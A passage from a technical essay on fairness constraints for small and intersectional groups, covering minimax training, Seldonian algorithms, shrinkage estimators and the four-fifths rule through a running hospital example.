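Minimax training can still produce a constant model if it uses the wrong error measure. *Resource-constrained Fairness* notes that minimax training treats inaccuracy as the harm. At the hospital, "always no" has an error rate of 2% in both groups, while the useful model's overall error rate is 8.8%. Diana, Gill and colleagues point out that minimising the worst miss rate instead leads to "always yes", so they cap the rate in every group and minimise overall error under that cap. On COMPAS, a 5% cap on false alarms gave an overall error of 39%, compared with 44% for a model with no false alarms.

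The worst group may also be worst only by chance. Suppose the hospital's fair model has a true miss rate of 20% in each of 40 cells and is tested on ten positives per cell. In about 74% of such samples, it misses at least half the positives in at least one cell. Minimax training on miss rates, with a limit on alarms, would concentrate on that cell. A flexible model could memorise the cell's ten positive patients. A simpler model might improve the cell only at the others' expense, and pure minimax training would let the miss rates in the other 39 cells rise to 45% to bring this one down from 50% to 45%.

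Diana, Gill and colleagues prove an upper bound on the difference between training and true error that depends mainly on the size of the smallest group. Ignoring constants, the bound for a linear model with ten parameters is about 0.4 when that group has 400 people and above 1 when it has eight, which guarantees nothing. Their tests on new data went well, but they used large datasets. Even then, the worst group in the network traffic data differed between the training and held-out data. Blum and colleagues add that for some populations, corrupting a small share of records can greatly reduce the accuracy of minimax training, whatever algorithm it uses.

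One advantage of minimax training over a penalty on gaps is that it doesn't reward making the small group worse off when noisy data make that group look unusually well served.

### When degeneration is likely

The number of groups largely determines how far chance gaps can push a model towards a constant answer. The next table shows how much the hospital's fair model would have to be diluted with "always no" to bring each typical chance gap between its best and worst cells down to 5 points.

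| Attributes combined | Cells | Typical chance gap | L | Positives caught, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 3 points | 1 | 320 |
| Sex, ethnicity | 10 | 20 points | 0.25 | 80 |
| Sex, ethnicity, age | 40 | 55 points | 0.09 | 29 |
| All four | 120 | 100 points | 0.05 | 16 |

Training will do this much damage only if it finds no cheaper repair. The risk is greatest when several of these conditions hold together:

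- The outcome is rare, and the objective counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.
- The tolerance is smaller than the sampling noise, and the constraint applies to the worst of many groups without weighting them by size.
- The model can't adjust its decisions for one group without changing them for others.
- The constraint takes priority over prediction, through a hard limit or a very large λ, as on German Credit without SAFER's gate.
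- The algorithm must return some model, and can't answer No Solution Found.

The first condition is the easiest to change. If the hospital counted a miss as 20 times as bad as a follow-up, the total loss would be 3,600 for its model, 7,450 for the version diluted to one eighth, and 8,000 for flagging nobody.

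## When does a demand for high confidence leave no usable model?

A Seldonian algorithm returns a model only if the data show, with the confidence the user demands, that the model meets the constraint. Otherwise it returns no model, which can avoid a degenerate one. At the hospital this rules out every model, even a perfectly fair one, because eight positives are too few to show that two miss rates are within 10 points of each other. Asking for less confidence would barely help, because the outcome depends mostly on the tolerance and the number of positives in the smallest group.

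### How a Seldonian algorithm works

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, named these algorithms after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. They wanted people who are not statisticians to be able to set limits on a model's behaviour. The basic version works as follows:

1. The user writes the constraint as a quantity g that must not exceed zero, and chooses a failure probability δ. For the hospital, g could be |m₁ − m₂| − 0.1, with δ = 0.05.
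2. The algorithm splits the data. Thomas and colleagues use 20% to select a model and 80% to test it.
3. On the selection data, the algorithm looks for the most accurate model that seems likely to pass the test. This model is the candidate.
4. On the test data, it measures g for the candidate and adds a margin for sampling noise. The result is an upper confidence bound on g.
5. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found.

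The guarantee is that the algorithm has at most a probability δ of returning a model that violates the constraint. This probability is taken over possible datasets, so it describes the algorithm rather than any single model. An algorithm that always returned No Solution Found would also satisfy the guarantee, so the guarantee alone doesn't make an algorithm useful.

The split keeps the test data independent of the candidate, so a user who gets No Solution Found can't simply keep trying new candidates on the same data. Thomas and colleagues describe a version that tests several candidates safely by dividing δ among them, as a Bonferroni correction does.

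The margin in step 4 can come from different formulas. For a rate measured on n people, Hoeffding's inequality gives

margin = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

This holds for any true rate and any sample size. Student's t gives a margin of t × s/√n, where s is the sample standard deviation and t is a multiplier that depends on δ and n. This margin is usually much smaller, but it assumes that the sample average is normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that relies on such an approximation quasi-Seldonian.

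### How much data it takes to get a model

Their main fairness experiment used records of 43,303 Brazilian university students to predict grades from scores on nine entrance exams. The constraint required, with 95% confidence, that the average prediction errors for men and women differ by at most 0.05 points on a four-point scale. Ordinary methods favoured men by about 0.27 points. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm cut the gap to 0.03 points or less, though its errors were slightly larger overall, and it never returned No Solution Found.

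This was an easy case because both groups were large and every student had a grade, so the test did not depend on a few positives. The algorithm always returned a model in 43,303 runs, each leaving out one student, but any two runs shared almost all their data, so together they amount to little more than one result.

In a simulation by Thomas and colleagues with less data, the algorithm often returned no model. They invented job applicants in two equally common groups and set a tolerance of 0.1. Using Student's t, the algorithm needed about 1,500 records to return a model more than half the time, compared with about 500,000 using Hoeffding's inequality. The gap is so large because Hoeffding's margin depends on the largest possible error, while the t margin depends on the typical spread of errors. The gap is much smaller for miss rates, where each result is either 0 or 1.

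*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) tested an algorithm called ELF on data about young people leaving US foster care. The model predicted who would find full-time work. Two constraints required the later effects of its predictions to be at least as good as under the existing model, one for Black people and one for white people. ELF returned no model with fewer than 1,000 records, but returned one 91% of the time with 4,096. Every model it returned met both constraints. At 1,000 records its accuracy was 83%, compared with over 90% for methods that ignored later effects, and the gap narrowed with more data.

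These results are encouraging, but the later effects were simulated, and in the example above, predictions strongly influenced them. When the influence was weaker, ELF more often returned no model because it could not distinguish a small benefit from noise.

More data does not always ensure that an algorithm returns a model. UMass's *Plotting*, a tutorial from the Seldonian project, ran a quasi-Seldonian algorithm 1,000 times at each sample size tested, from 32 to 65,536. The model's mean squared error had to be between 1.25 and 2.0. The share of runs that returned a model rose with sample size but levelled off near 80%.

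A likely reason is that the algorithm selects for low error, so as more data makes the test more precise, it also picks candidates closer to the limit of 1.25. Thomas and colleagues' general algorithm allows for this by doubling the margin when it predicts whether a candidate will pass. With 40% of the data used for selection and a failure probability of 10%, that rule would produce a pass rate of about 79% however large the dataset became. Under the rule, an unfair model gets through only if it looks fair by chance in both parts of the data, which explains why the tutorial's algorithm broke its constraints in at most 0.5% of runs, far below the 10% allowed.

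The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial E* turned the grade data into a yes-or-no prediction and tried five constraints, including a miss-rate difference of at most 0.2 and a selection-rate ratio of at least 0.8. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm needed the most data to return a model, but it was the only method that met the constraints at every sample size. Fairlearn's models were accurate with almost any amount of data but usually broke the ratio constraint.

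### What the guarantee costs for miss rates

A constraint on the difference between two miss rates needs an upper and a lower bound for each rate, so there are four bounds. Giving each a failure probability of 0.05/4 keeps the total at 5%. If the two measured rates are equal, the model passes when the two groups' margins add up to no more than 0.1. With equally large groups, each margin can be 0.05, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

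n = ln(4/0.05)/(2 × 0.05²) ≈ 880 positives in each group

At a base rate of 2%, that is about 44,000 people in each group for the test data alone. If the algorithm also sets aside 20% of the records to select the candidate, the total is 55,000 per group.

Equal measured rates are also the best case. With 880 positives per group, the margins are as large as the tolerance, so almost any measured difference leads to a refusal. A fair model with a miss rate of 20% needs about 1,360 positives per group to pass four times in five.

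The hospital has far too few records for this. Even if it used all of them for testing, the margin would be 52 points for the small group, which has eight positives, and 10.5 points for the large group, which has 200. The large group's margin alone exceeds the tolerance. If both groups grew in proportion, their margins would add up to 10 points when the small group had about 316 positives and the hospital had about 790,000 records, 40 times as many as now.

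The required number of positives grows slowly with the confidence level, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. It rises from 880 per group at 95% confidence to 1,660 at 99.9%, and falls only to 600 at 80%. It also grows slowly with the number of groups, for the same reason. Covering 228 groups at once, with two bounds for each, takes about 1,820 positives per group, but it is difficult to find that many in every group.

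Constraints on ratios require much more data than constraints on differences. If two groups have equal measured miss rates, proving that the ratio of their true rates is below 1.1 requires each margin to be at most 1/21 of the measured rate. At a miss rate of 20%, this takes about 24,000 positives in each group. At 2%, the margin must be ten times smaller, so each group needs 100 times as many positives, or about 2.4 million. This agrees with the argument in *No-Free-Fairness* that guarantees on ratios face sharper statistical trade-offs than guarantees on differences.

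Part of this cost comes from Hoeffding's inequality itself, which allows for the noisiest possible rate, 50%. Other bounds take account of the fact that lower rates are less noisy. An empirical Bernstein bound uses the variance V measured in the sample:

margin = √(2V × ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 × ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

The exact binomial bound is the one-sided form of the Clopper–Pearson interval. The table shows how many positives each group needs at 95% confidence if the measured rates are equal.

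| Constraint | Measured miss rate | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of at most 0.1 | 20% | 880 | 1,070 | 340 |
| Ratio below 1.1 | 20% | 24,000 | 20,000 | 9,000 |
| Ratio below 1.1 | 2% | 2.4 million | 240,000 | 110,000 |

The empirical Bernstein bound is worse than Hoeffding's in the top row because its second term is large when n is small. The exact bound is best in every row. Its guarantee holds at any sample size if patients are independent, so an algorithm that used it would be fully Seldonian. A t-based bound would need about 325 positives in the top row, barely fewer than the exact bound's 340, so there is little reason to accept the t approximation for miss rates.

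Some constraints remain out of reach even with the exact bound. In the bottom row, each group needs 110,000 positives, which at a base rate of 2% means 5.5 million people per group.

### When the margin is zero

The t approximation can also fail in the opposite direction, by approving a model on almost no evidence. If the model misses none of the small group's eight positives, the margin is zero, like the width of the Wald interval, and the algorithm treats the group's miss rate as exactly 0%. The exact upper bound at the same confidence level is 42%.

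Suppose a model misses 2% of the large group's positives and 20% of the small group's. The true gap is 18 points, which exceeds the tolerance of 10. In 17% of samples, however, the model misses none of the small group's eight positives. If it misses four of the large group's 200, the t-based bound on the gap is about 4 points, and the model passes. The chance of wrongly passing the model is therefore more than three times the 5% failure probability the user asked for.

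Thomas and colleagues say that quasi-Seldonian guarantees are approximate, and Weber and colleagues justify the normal approximation only for large enough samples. But the Seldonian Toolkit supports only quasi-Seldonian algorithms, so its users have to check for themselves whether their samples are large enough. An exact binomial bound would remove the need for this check, as would the Dirichlet model that Ferrara and colleagues use for small groups.

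A zero margin also favors constant models. If the hospital's candidate model flags nobody, both measured miss rates are 100% with no variation, so the model passes a difference or ratio constraint on miss rates even with eight positives. Passing it is correct, since it does treat the groups alike, but an algorithm that selects candidates for accuracy could easily return such a model.

Something like this may have happened in *Example*, a case study for the toolkit in which Lacy trained a model on records of 286 patients to predict whether breast cancer would return. One set of constraints required the miss rates for patients before and after menopause to be within 20%, 10% or 5% of each other, as a ratio. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm began returning models at around 100 records. If the miss rates were near 50%, exact bounds for the 5% limit would need over 7,000 recurrences in each group.

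A model that predicted no recurrence for anyone would pass with very little data, and a lucky sample with little variation could also let a model pass. Lacy reports that the algorithm was always fair, but there were only 50 trials at each sample size. Even if all 50 had returned a model, zero violations would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%.

### Newer finite-sample methods

Newer methods adjust an existing model, protect the data that other models learn from, or choose which data to collect next. With only eight positive cases, none of them can certify a close match between groups.

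Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, start with a trained model and shift its decision boundary until the measured gap is below the tolerance minus a margin. They use the smallest shift that achieves this, to preserve accuracy. The margin depends only on the group sizes and the failure probability, so the guarantee doesn't assume anything about the distribution of the data. For a constraint on miss rates, each group adds

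72 × √(2 × ln(4e²)/n) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2n))

to the margin, where n is its number of positives. The larger term covers every possible shift at once, which lets the method choose the shift and measure the gap on the same data. The original model must still come from separate data.

The guarantee applies only if the tolerance is at least twice the total margin. With the published constants, which Hou and Zhang did not try to make small, meeting this condition at a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence would take about 57 million positives in each group. Without the larger term, it would take about 3,500, still four times as many as the Seldonian test requires when the measured rates are equal.

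Their lower bound applies when the tolerance is too small compared with the margin. For some populations, any algorithm that guarantees fairness must then be less accurate than the best fair model by an amount that doesn't shrink. An algorithm that must always return a model will therefore return a poor one in some cases. The loss of accuracy can also be much larger when the model may not use group membership, because it then has to infer who belongs to which group.

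*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) applies the Seldonian guarantee to a representation, a compressed version of people's records that others can use to train models. In one experiment, the gap in selection rates for any model trained on the representation had to be at most 0.2, with 90% confidence. The method met this target with as little as 10% of the training data. An ordinary representation broke the limit more than 10% of the time when it used less than 65% of the data. This problem is easier than the hospital's because a limit of 0.2 is loose and selection rates count everyone in a group.

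An organisation that can still collect data can collect more from the groups where evidence is lacking. *Selection of the Best Policy under Fairness Constraints for Subpopulations* (Zhu, Wu and Zheng, 2026) studies how to choose one policy for everyone when its average result must reach a minimum in every group. At each step, the paper's algorithm selects which policy to try on which group, and it stops when confidence in the final choice is high enough.

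They illustrate the savings with three treatments and two equally large groups. The minimum average result is zero.

| Treatment | Group 1 | Group 2 | Overall | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| B | 1 | slightly below 0 | about 0.5 | no |
| C | 4 | −1 | 1.5 | no |

Treatment C has the best overall result but harms group 2, so A is the right choice. Showing that B falls just short in group 2 would take a lot of data, but this is unnecessary because B is worse than A overall. In a case study based on a large stroke trial, a minimum for elderly patients changed which treatment ranked first.

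The algorithm of Zhu and colleagues can also answer that no policy is acceptable, but only when the data show with confidence that every policy fails in at least one group. A Seldonian algorithm returns No Solution Found whenever it lacks proof of fairness. Zhu and colleagues' answer is a stronger claim, so it requires more data, and the amount grows without limit as a result approaches the minimum.

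*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to move gradually from a trusted policy toward a new one, instead of simply accepting or rejecting the new one. The method limits how many times more likely any action can be under the new policy than under the trusted one. It reweights past data from the trusted policy to estimate how much harm to expect at each limit. It starts with a cautious limit and loosens it only as far as the user's risk tolerance allows. A hospital could use the same idea to follow a new model partway instead of rejecting it outright.

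This guarantee is weaker in that it controls the average harm over many possible datasets, not the probability of exceeding the tolerance. It also applies only to the population as a whole unless the user calibrates each group separately. The simplest form of the underlying technique, conformal risk control, adds one imaginary worst-case result to the data. With eight positives and no misses, the adjusted miss rate is 1/9, or about 11%, which exceeds a 10% limit.

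### Is refusal a fault?

A Seldonian algorithm returns a model only if every group passes, so one small group can block the model. If the hospital checked 228 groups and 227 of them had a million positives each, a single group with eight would still lead to No Solution Found. Thomas and colleagues' version depends especially strongly on the smaller group because it pairs each person in one group with someone in the other and ignores anyone left over. A test of the hospital's miss rates would use eight pairs and discard 192 of the large group's positives.

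The veto can harm the people it is meant to protect. Suppose the hospital's current procedure misses 30% of positives in every group, while the new model would miss 20%. Refusing the model means missing 40 more of the 400 positives, including about one of the small group's eight. But the hospital doesn't know the model's true miss rates, and missing two of the eight in a test is also compatible with a true miss rate of 60% in the small group. Adopting the model would then double that group's misses.

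Whether refusing to return a model is sensible therefore depends on what is used instead. Thomas and colleagues recommend their approach mainly where an existing system can stay in use. In their simulations of insulin treatment for diabetes, a new dosing policy could not make dangerously low blood sugar more common than it was under the current policy. If the algorithm refused to return a new policy, treatment stayed the same. Across 200 trials, the algorithm never adopted a policy that broke the constraint, and it could find improvements with three to six months of data.

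The hospital's constraint, by contrast, compares groups with each other, not the new model with the old system. Thomas and colleagues do not require the existing system to pass the same test. If the hospital refuses a model because its gap is uncertain, it could keep a procedure with a larger gap. It should therefore measure the current procedure's miss rates before treating refusal as the safe option.

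No Solution Found also has several possible causes. UMass mentions constraints that conflict with each other and demands for more confidence than the data can support. A poor search for candidates can produce the same output. The hospital can identify a lack of data before training by calculating what the margins would be if the measured rates were equal. If the margins add up to more than the tolerance, even a perfectly fair model would fail, so a refusal would not be evidence about the model's quality.

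In that situation, returning no model is the correct result of the test the hospital chose, but it is not evidence against the model. Thomas and colleagues argue that a lack of data doesn't justify going back to methods with no guarantee. They mention a weaker option, which is to return a model unless the data show with high confidence that it violates the constraint. If the large group's miss rate were known to be 20%, such a test at 95% confidence would reject a model for harming the small group only if the model missed at least six of that group's eight positives.

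## Can small groups borrow information from larger ones?

Suppose the hospital's model misses three of the small group's eight positives. The measured miss rate is 37.5%, but if the other groups have rates near 20%, the true rate is probably lower than measured. Shrinkage moves a noisy group estimate towards a value predicted from other groups, and moves it further the noisier it is. This makes estimates for small groups more accurate on average, but it can also hide the model's poor performance on a particular group.

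### How shrinkage works

The simplest version moves each group's measured rate towards the overall rate:

estimate = overall rate + w × (measured rate − overall rate)

w = true variance between groups / (true variance between groups + sampling variance)

Suppose the true miss rates of the hospital's groups have a standard deviation of 5 points (a variance of 0.0025). In the group with 8 positives, the sampling variance is 0.02, so w is 0.11 and the estimate is 20% + 0.11 × 17.5 points, or about 22%. In the large group, w is 0.76. The formula is much older than research on algorithmic fairness. According to *On estimation of mean squared errors of benchmarked empirical Bayes estimators* (2013), Fay and Herriot introduced the underlying model in 1979 to estimate incomes in places with fewer than 1,000 people.

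If the 5-point spread is right, shrinkage cuts the typical error for the small group from 14.1 points to 4.7. But the hospital could get nearly all of that improvement without any data from the group, because assuming a rate of 20% gives a typical error of 5 points.

The hospital also has to estimate the spread, for example with Lum and colleagues' correction for noise. But with 400 positives in 120 cells, a true spread of 5 points could easily produce an estimate anywhere from 0 to 12 points. The small group's estimated miss rate would be 20% with a spread estimate of 0 and 27% with an estimate of 12.

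The overall rate is a crude target for shrinkage. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) estimated how accurately language models answer questions on particular topics, and shrank each measured rate towards a regression prediction based on data from other topics and models. The combined estimates had a mean squared error about 30% lower than the measured rates and 20% lower than the regression alone. They relied mostly on the regression for topics with at most 15 questions and mostly on the measured rates for larger topics. Their 95% intervals were about 20% narrower than the usual intervals, but in some cases contained the true value only slightly more than 90% of the time.

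### Structured regression

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, combine the prediction and the shrinkage in one model. They tested it on hospital records of diabetes patients, in 32 groups defined by race, age and sex:

1. Describe each group with yes-or-no features for its race, age band and sex, and with averages such as its number of earlier hospital visits and its share of positives.
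2. Add one more feature for each full intersection, such as Hispanic women over 80. This is the interaction term, and it lets a group differ from what its separate attributes predict.
3. Fit the group rates with the lasso, a regression that charges a penalty for every non-zero coefficient. Each group's squared error counts in inverse proportion to its sampling variance.
4. Choose the size of the penalty, λ, by ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to nine-tenths of the data and checks it on the rest.

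With λ at zero, the method returns the measured rates. With a very large λ, it gives every group the same rate.

Ordinary confidence intervals would be too narrow, because the lasso biases its estimates by design. Herlihy and colleagues use the lasso to select features, then fit a second regression that penalises only the features the lasso left out. They resample the residuals many times, refit the model each time and take the interval from the resulting estimates.

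To measure accuracy, the researchers drew samples of 5,000 admissions from a dataset of 73,988 and compared the estimates with the rates in the full data. Across six performance measures, structured regression had a substantially lower average error than the standard estimator, which is each group's measured rate. The improvement was far larger in groups of at most 25 admissions than in bigger ones. Two simpler shrinkage methods did about as well. Structured regression tended to be best in the small groups, while empirical Bayes, one of the two simpler methods, was marginally better in the large ones. The new intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true values about as often as they should.

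Miss rates remained hard to estimate. The intervals were wide and overlapped for most groups, and a test detected no variation between groups. Herlihy and colleagues conclude that the samples were too small, and warn against reading the result as evidence of equal performance.

The simple formula multiplies a group's deviation by w, whereas the lasso subtracts a fixed amount, inversely proportional to the group's sample size, and sets the deviation to zero if nothing is left. Suppose the penalty takes 1 point off the large group's deviation and therefore 25 points off the small group's. Three misses out of eight would then give an estimate of 20%. Eight misses out of eight would give 75%, compared with only 29% under the simple formula. The lasso is therefore more responsive than the formula to overwhelming evidence, but less responsive to moderate evidence of a problem.

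Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, developed a successor that writes a group's rate as a sum:

group rate = default + shared effect + sex effect + age effect + effect of this intersection

SureMap estimates a separate spread for each effect from the data. If intersections often differ from what sex and age predict, the spread for intersections will be large and the method will shrink them less. SureMap was always competitive with earlier methods, and clearly better on some intersectional data. It can also use summary figures from other organisations that run the same model, and adding just one organisation improved accuracy. This may be the most useful kind of borrowing for the hospital, because another hospital can supply results for the same small group. However, the model must behave similarly in both places. SureMap also assumes that one person's result is equally noisy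 in every group, which is doubtful for miss rates near zero.

### Bayesian models of groups and scores

*Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) uses a hierarchical logistic regression. Like an ordinary logistic regression, it predicts each group's log odds from the group's separate attributes, but it also lets the group's log odds vary around that prediction by an amount estimated from the data. This gives a distribution of plausible rates for each group, from which an auditor can calculate any fairness measure.

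To test how well this works with sparse data, they compared estimates from 1% of two datasets with estimates from the full datasets. The table shows the average error in the differential fairness score, which is a log ratio.

| Method | Adult census data | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rates | 2.11 | 0.54 |
| Measured rates with pseudo-counts | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Bayesian logistic regression, no interactions | 0.57 | 0.21 |
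| Hierarchical logistic regression | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Bayesian neural network | 2.21 | 0.88 |

An error of 2.11 on this scale means the ratio is wrong by a factor of about 8, and an error of 0.34 means a factor of 1.4. On the census data, the hierarchical model was a large improvement, but on COMPAS the model without interactions did better. The neural network was worse than the measured rates on both datasets. The "true" values were medians across all the models, and Foulds and colleagues had merged the smallest racial groups into "other". The results are therefore weak evidence about groups as small as the hospital's.

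In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) model risk scores instead of error rates. A miss rate depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls, so a patient just below the threshold counts the same as one far below it. Miller and colleagues fit a distribution of scores for each group and outcome, sharing information between related groups, and calculate error rates from the fitted distributions.

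This method gets more information from eight positives, but only if the distribution has roughly the right shape. In simulations where race interacted with age, a version without interactions gave a much less accurate estimate of how well the model ranks patients than the raw data alone. Miller and colleagues check whether the fitted distribution predicts new scores at least as well as a simple smoothed curve for each group, and recommend using the raw estimate if it doesn't. The check detected the poor fit in their simulations, but eight scores would rarely be enough to reveal one. Herlihy and colleagues found that the method's intervals contained the true values too rarely on the diabetes data.

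### Adding patients whose outcomes are unknown

A hospital may have risk scores for many patients whose diagnosis nobody has confirmed. In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) use such unlabelled records to estimate error rates. They first use the labelled records to fit a curve for each group that converts scores into probabilities. The parameters of the curves come from a shared distribution, so a group with few labels gets a curve similar to the others'. They then apply the curves to the unlabelled records and count expected positives above and below the threshold.

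With 200 labelled records from the Adult data, the average error in estimating a neural network's sensitivity gap between men and women fell from 16.3 points to 4.3. On German Credit, it rose from only 0.7 points to 1.6. The intervals also became overconfident as the number of labels grew, probably because the curves had the wrong shape, which more unlabelled data cannot correct.

When outcomes are rare, a small error in the curve can greatly change the estimated miss rate. For example, the hospital's small group might have 10,000 unlabelled patients, of whom the model flags 1,000, including 160 positives. If the 9,000 unflagged patients have an average risk of 0.44%, they include about 40 positives and the miss rate is 20%. If the curve puts their average risk at 0.89%, the estimate rises to about 80 missed positives and a miss rate of 33%. The hospital's labelled data are expected to include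 fewer than two positives among the group's unflagged patients, so this part of the curve would come almost entirely from other groups.

Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, say that Ji and colleagues' method is precise but may be biased. Gao and Gronsbell's method also predicts the missing outcomes, but it makes the prediction errors in the labelled data average about zero among flagged patients and among unflagged ones. This makes the estimates accurate in large samples even if the curve has the wrong shape, provided that the hospital chose at random which patients to label.

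In audits of health records and medical images, this cut the variance by about half, as doubling the number of labelled patients would. For the hospital's small group, it would reduce the standard error from 14 points to 10 at best. Gao and Gronsbell fit each group separately and assume that each has enough labelled data. Their method borrows only from a group's own unlabelled members, which is safer but gives the smallest groups little help.

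### Bounds from single attributes

Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, ask how unfair a model can be to intersections of groups when an auditor knows only its selection rates for separate attributes such as sex and race. If the attributes are independent both in the population and among people who receive the same decision, the largest log ratio of selection rates between intersections is at most the sum of the largest log ratios for the separate attributes. If the lowest selection rate is 0.8 times the highest for sex and also for race, the lowest rate for an intersection can be as low as 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) times the highest, so a model can pass the four-fifths rule on each attribute but fail it on their intersection.

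The second assumption excludes the most worrying cases, such as Kearns and colleagues' example of a model that selects only Black men and white women. The assumption fails there because, among the people selected, knowing someone's sex tells you their race.

For the general case, Molina and Loiseau prove a bound that holds for all but a share δ of comparisons between groups:

largest log ratio ≤ sum for the separate attributes + 2√2 × s/√δ

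Here s measures how far the data are from the two assumptions. Auditors can estimate s from the whole dataset even when some intersections have too few people, but the bound is loose. With δ = 0.1, an s of only 0.1 multiplies the permitted ratio by about 2.4. The bound also exempts a share δ of the comparisons. A group with 2% of the population appears in about 4% of them, so the bound could hold with δ = 0.1 without limiting disparities for the hospital's small group. Himmelreich and colleagues object to the definition because it lets a few people face severe discrimination.

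Molina and Loiseau also drop the last term and use the sum as an approximation. On US census data with eight attributes, the approximation was reasonably close to the true value, and closer when they combined some attributes where the data allowed. With only 2,000 records, estimates using pseudo-counts barely changed with the true unfairness, because the pseudo-counts outweighed the data. But the approximation was close to zero on synthetic data where disparities between intersections cancelled out within each attribute.

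### Does an intersection resemble its parts?

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in 1989 and argued that the discrimination Black women face cannot be understood as race or sex discrimination alone. Pooling seems to rely on the opposite assumption, because it moves the estimate for Black women towards the value predicted from the results for Black people and for women. It may therefore hide the harm an auditor is looking for.

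A model with interaction terms doesn't have to make this assumption. If the small group in the hospital example had 640 positives and a true miss rate of 40%, the simple formula would give an estimate of about 38%. Pooling also has less effect when intersectional effects are common, because the estimated spread between groups is larger. In Kearns and colleagues' example, the differences between intersections are so large that a model with interaction terms would hardly shrink them.

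Borrowing information from larger groups fails for a small group that is an isolated exception. Suppose one of 120 groups has a miss rate of 40% and the rest have 20%. The standard deviation of the true rates is then only 1.8 points, and if the exception has eight positives, its estimate will average about 20.5%. Even with an assumed standard deviation of 5 points, the average would be 22%. Similarly, in a model with an interaction term for each combination of attributes, weak evidence keeps that term close to zero, so the estimate stays close to what the attributes predict separately.

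Herlihy and colleagues analysed 4,282 speech recordings from only 105 people and found a clear interaction between race and sex in speech recognition error rates. When they counted each speaker once, race and sex still mattered separately, but the evidence for an interaction disappeared. They note that an interaction may still exist. Their test can also produce false positives. In one simulation, only the number of diagnoses affected the results, but the test indicated an interaction between age and race.

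Pooling hides how uncertain the miss rate is in a group of eight, although it does not destroy strong evidence, because the raw rates would not reliably reveal an isolated harm either. For three misses out of eight, the exact interval runs from 9% to 76%, while the pooled interval, assuming a spread of 5 points between groups, runs from 13% to 31%. If the group's true miss rate were 40%, the pooled interval would never include it, even if the model missed all eight patients. The narrower interval is justified only if the hospital has good reason to believe that groups rarely differ by that much.

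Pooled estimates are a reasonable way to describe many groups at once if the auditor prints the raw counts and exact intervals beside them. Leaving small groups out of the analysis is no better, and neither is merging them into "other", which pools them completely and gives every group the same estimate.

### Pooling in a measurement and in a constraint

Estimates that are accurate for individual groups can still give an inaccurate picture of the disparity between them. If every group had eight positives and the true miss rates had a spread of 5 points, the measured rates would have a spread of about 15 points and the pooled estimates only 1.7. Miller and colleagues also point out that pooling makes the groups' estimates depend on each other, which complicates comparing any two of them. An auditor who wants to know how unequal the groups are should estimate the spread directly, not calculate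 it from the pooled rates.

A constraint on pooled estimates can become meaningless when the assumed spread makes it impossible to fail. With a spread of 5 points, the small group's estimate is at most 29%, so it can never be more than 10 points above the overall rate of 20%. Every model would pass the difference constraint for this group, even one that missed all eight positives. A developer should therefore not use a pooled interval to certify a model unless independent evidence strongly supports the assumption behind it.

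Shrinking the gap before penalising it in training would reduce fairness overfitting, because a chance gap of 17.5 points would count as about 2. But a real gap would shrink by the same factor. Training could also improve the small group's estimate without helping anyone in it. If the miss rate fell from 20% to 15% in every other group, the estimate for a small group that still had three misses out of eight would fall from 22% to about 18%. Molina and Loiseau suggest using their approximation in training, and Foulds and colleagues planned to build uncertainty into learning algorithms, but neither paper tested whether the resulting models treat small groups better.

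## What should happen when a group is too small to test?

With eight positives, the hospital can rarely prove that its model is unfair to the small group and can never prove that it is fair within 10 points. Whether the model goes into use therefore depends on which of the two the hospital must prove. US employers have faced this problem since 1978, when federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, a ratio constraint on hiring, with an exception for small numbers.

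### The four-fifths rule and its exceptions

The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Four agencies issued them, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal ban on job discrimination. Under the EEOC's version, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A smaller gap generally doesn't count, but it can if it is both statistically and practically significant.

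The guidelines deal with thin data in three ways:

- A gap that breaks the rule may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant.
- If the numbers suggest adverse impact but are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider results from a longer period, or from another place that uses the same procedure in a similar way.
- If an employer kept no records, the agencies may infer adverse impact from that failure, provided that the employer has fewer workers from the group than the labour market would suggest.

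The exception for small numbers puts the risk of error on applicants, because an employer can reject every member of a small group without producing a statistically significant result. The provision on missing records puts the risk on the employer, which can't protect itself by not keeping records.

Raghavan and Kim explain that courts treat the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb rather than a legal definition of discrimination, and usually ask for a significance test as well. The plaintiff first has to show a disparity that chance is unlikely to explain. The employer can then defend the practice as necessary for the job, and the plaintiff can reply that a less discriminatory alternative would work. A complaint about a very small group will therefore often fail before the employer has to justify anything.

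### How often the rule is wrong

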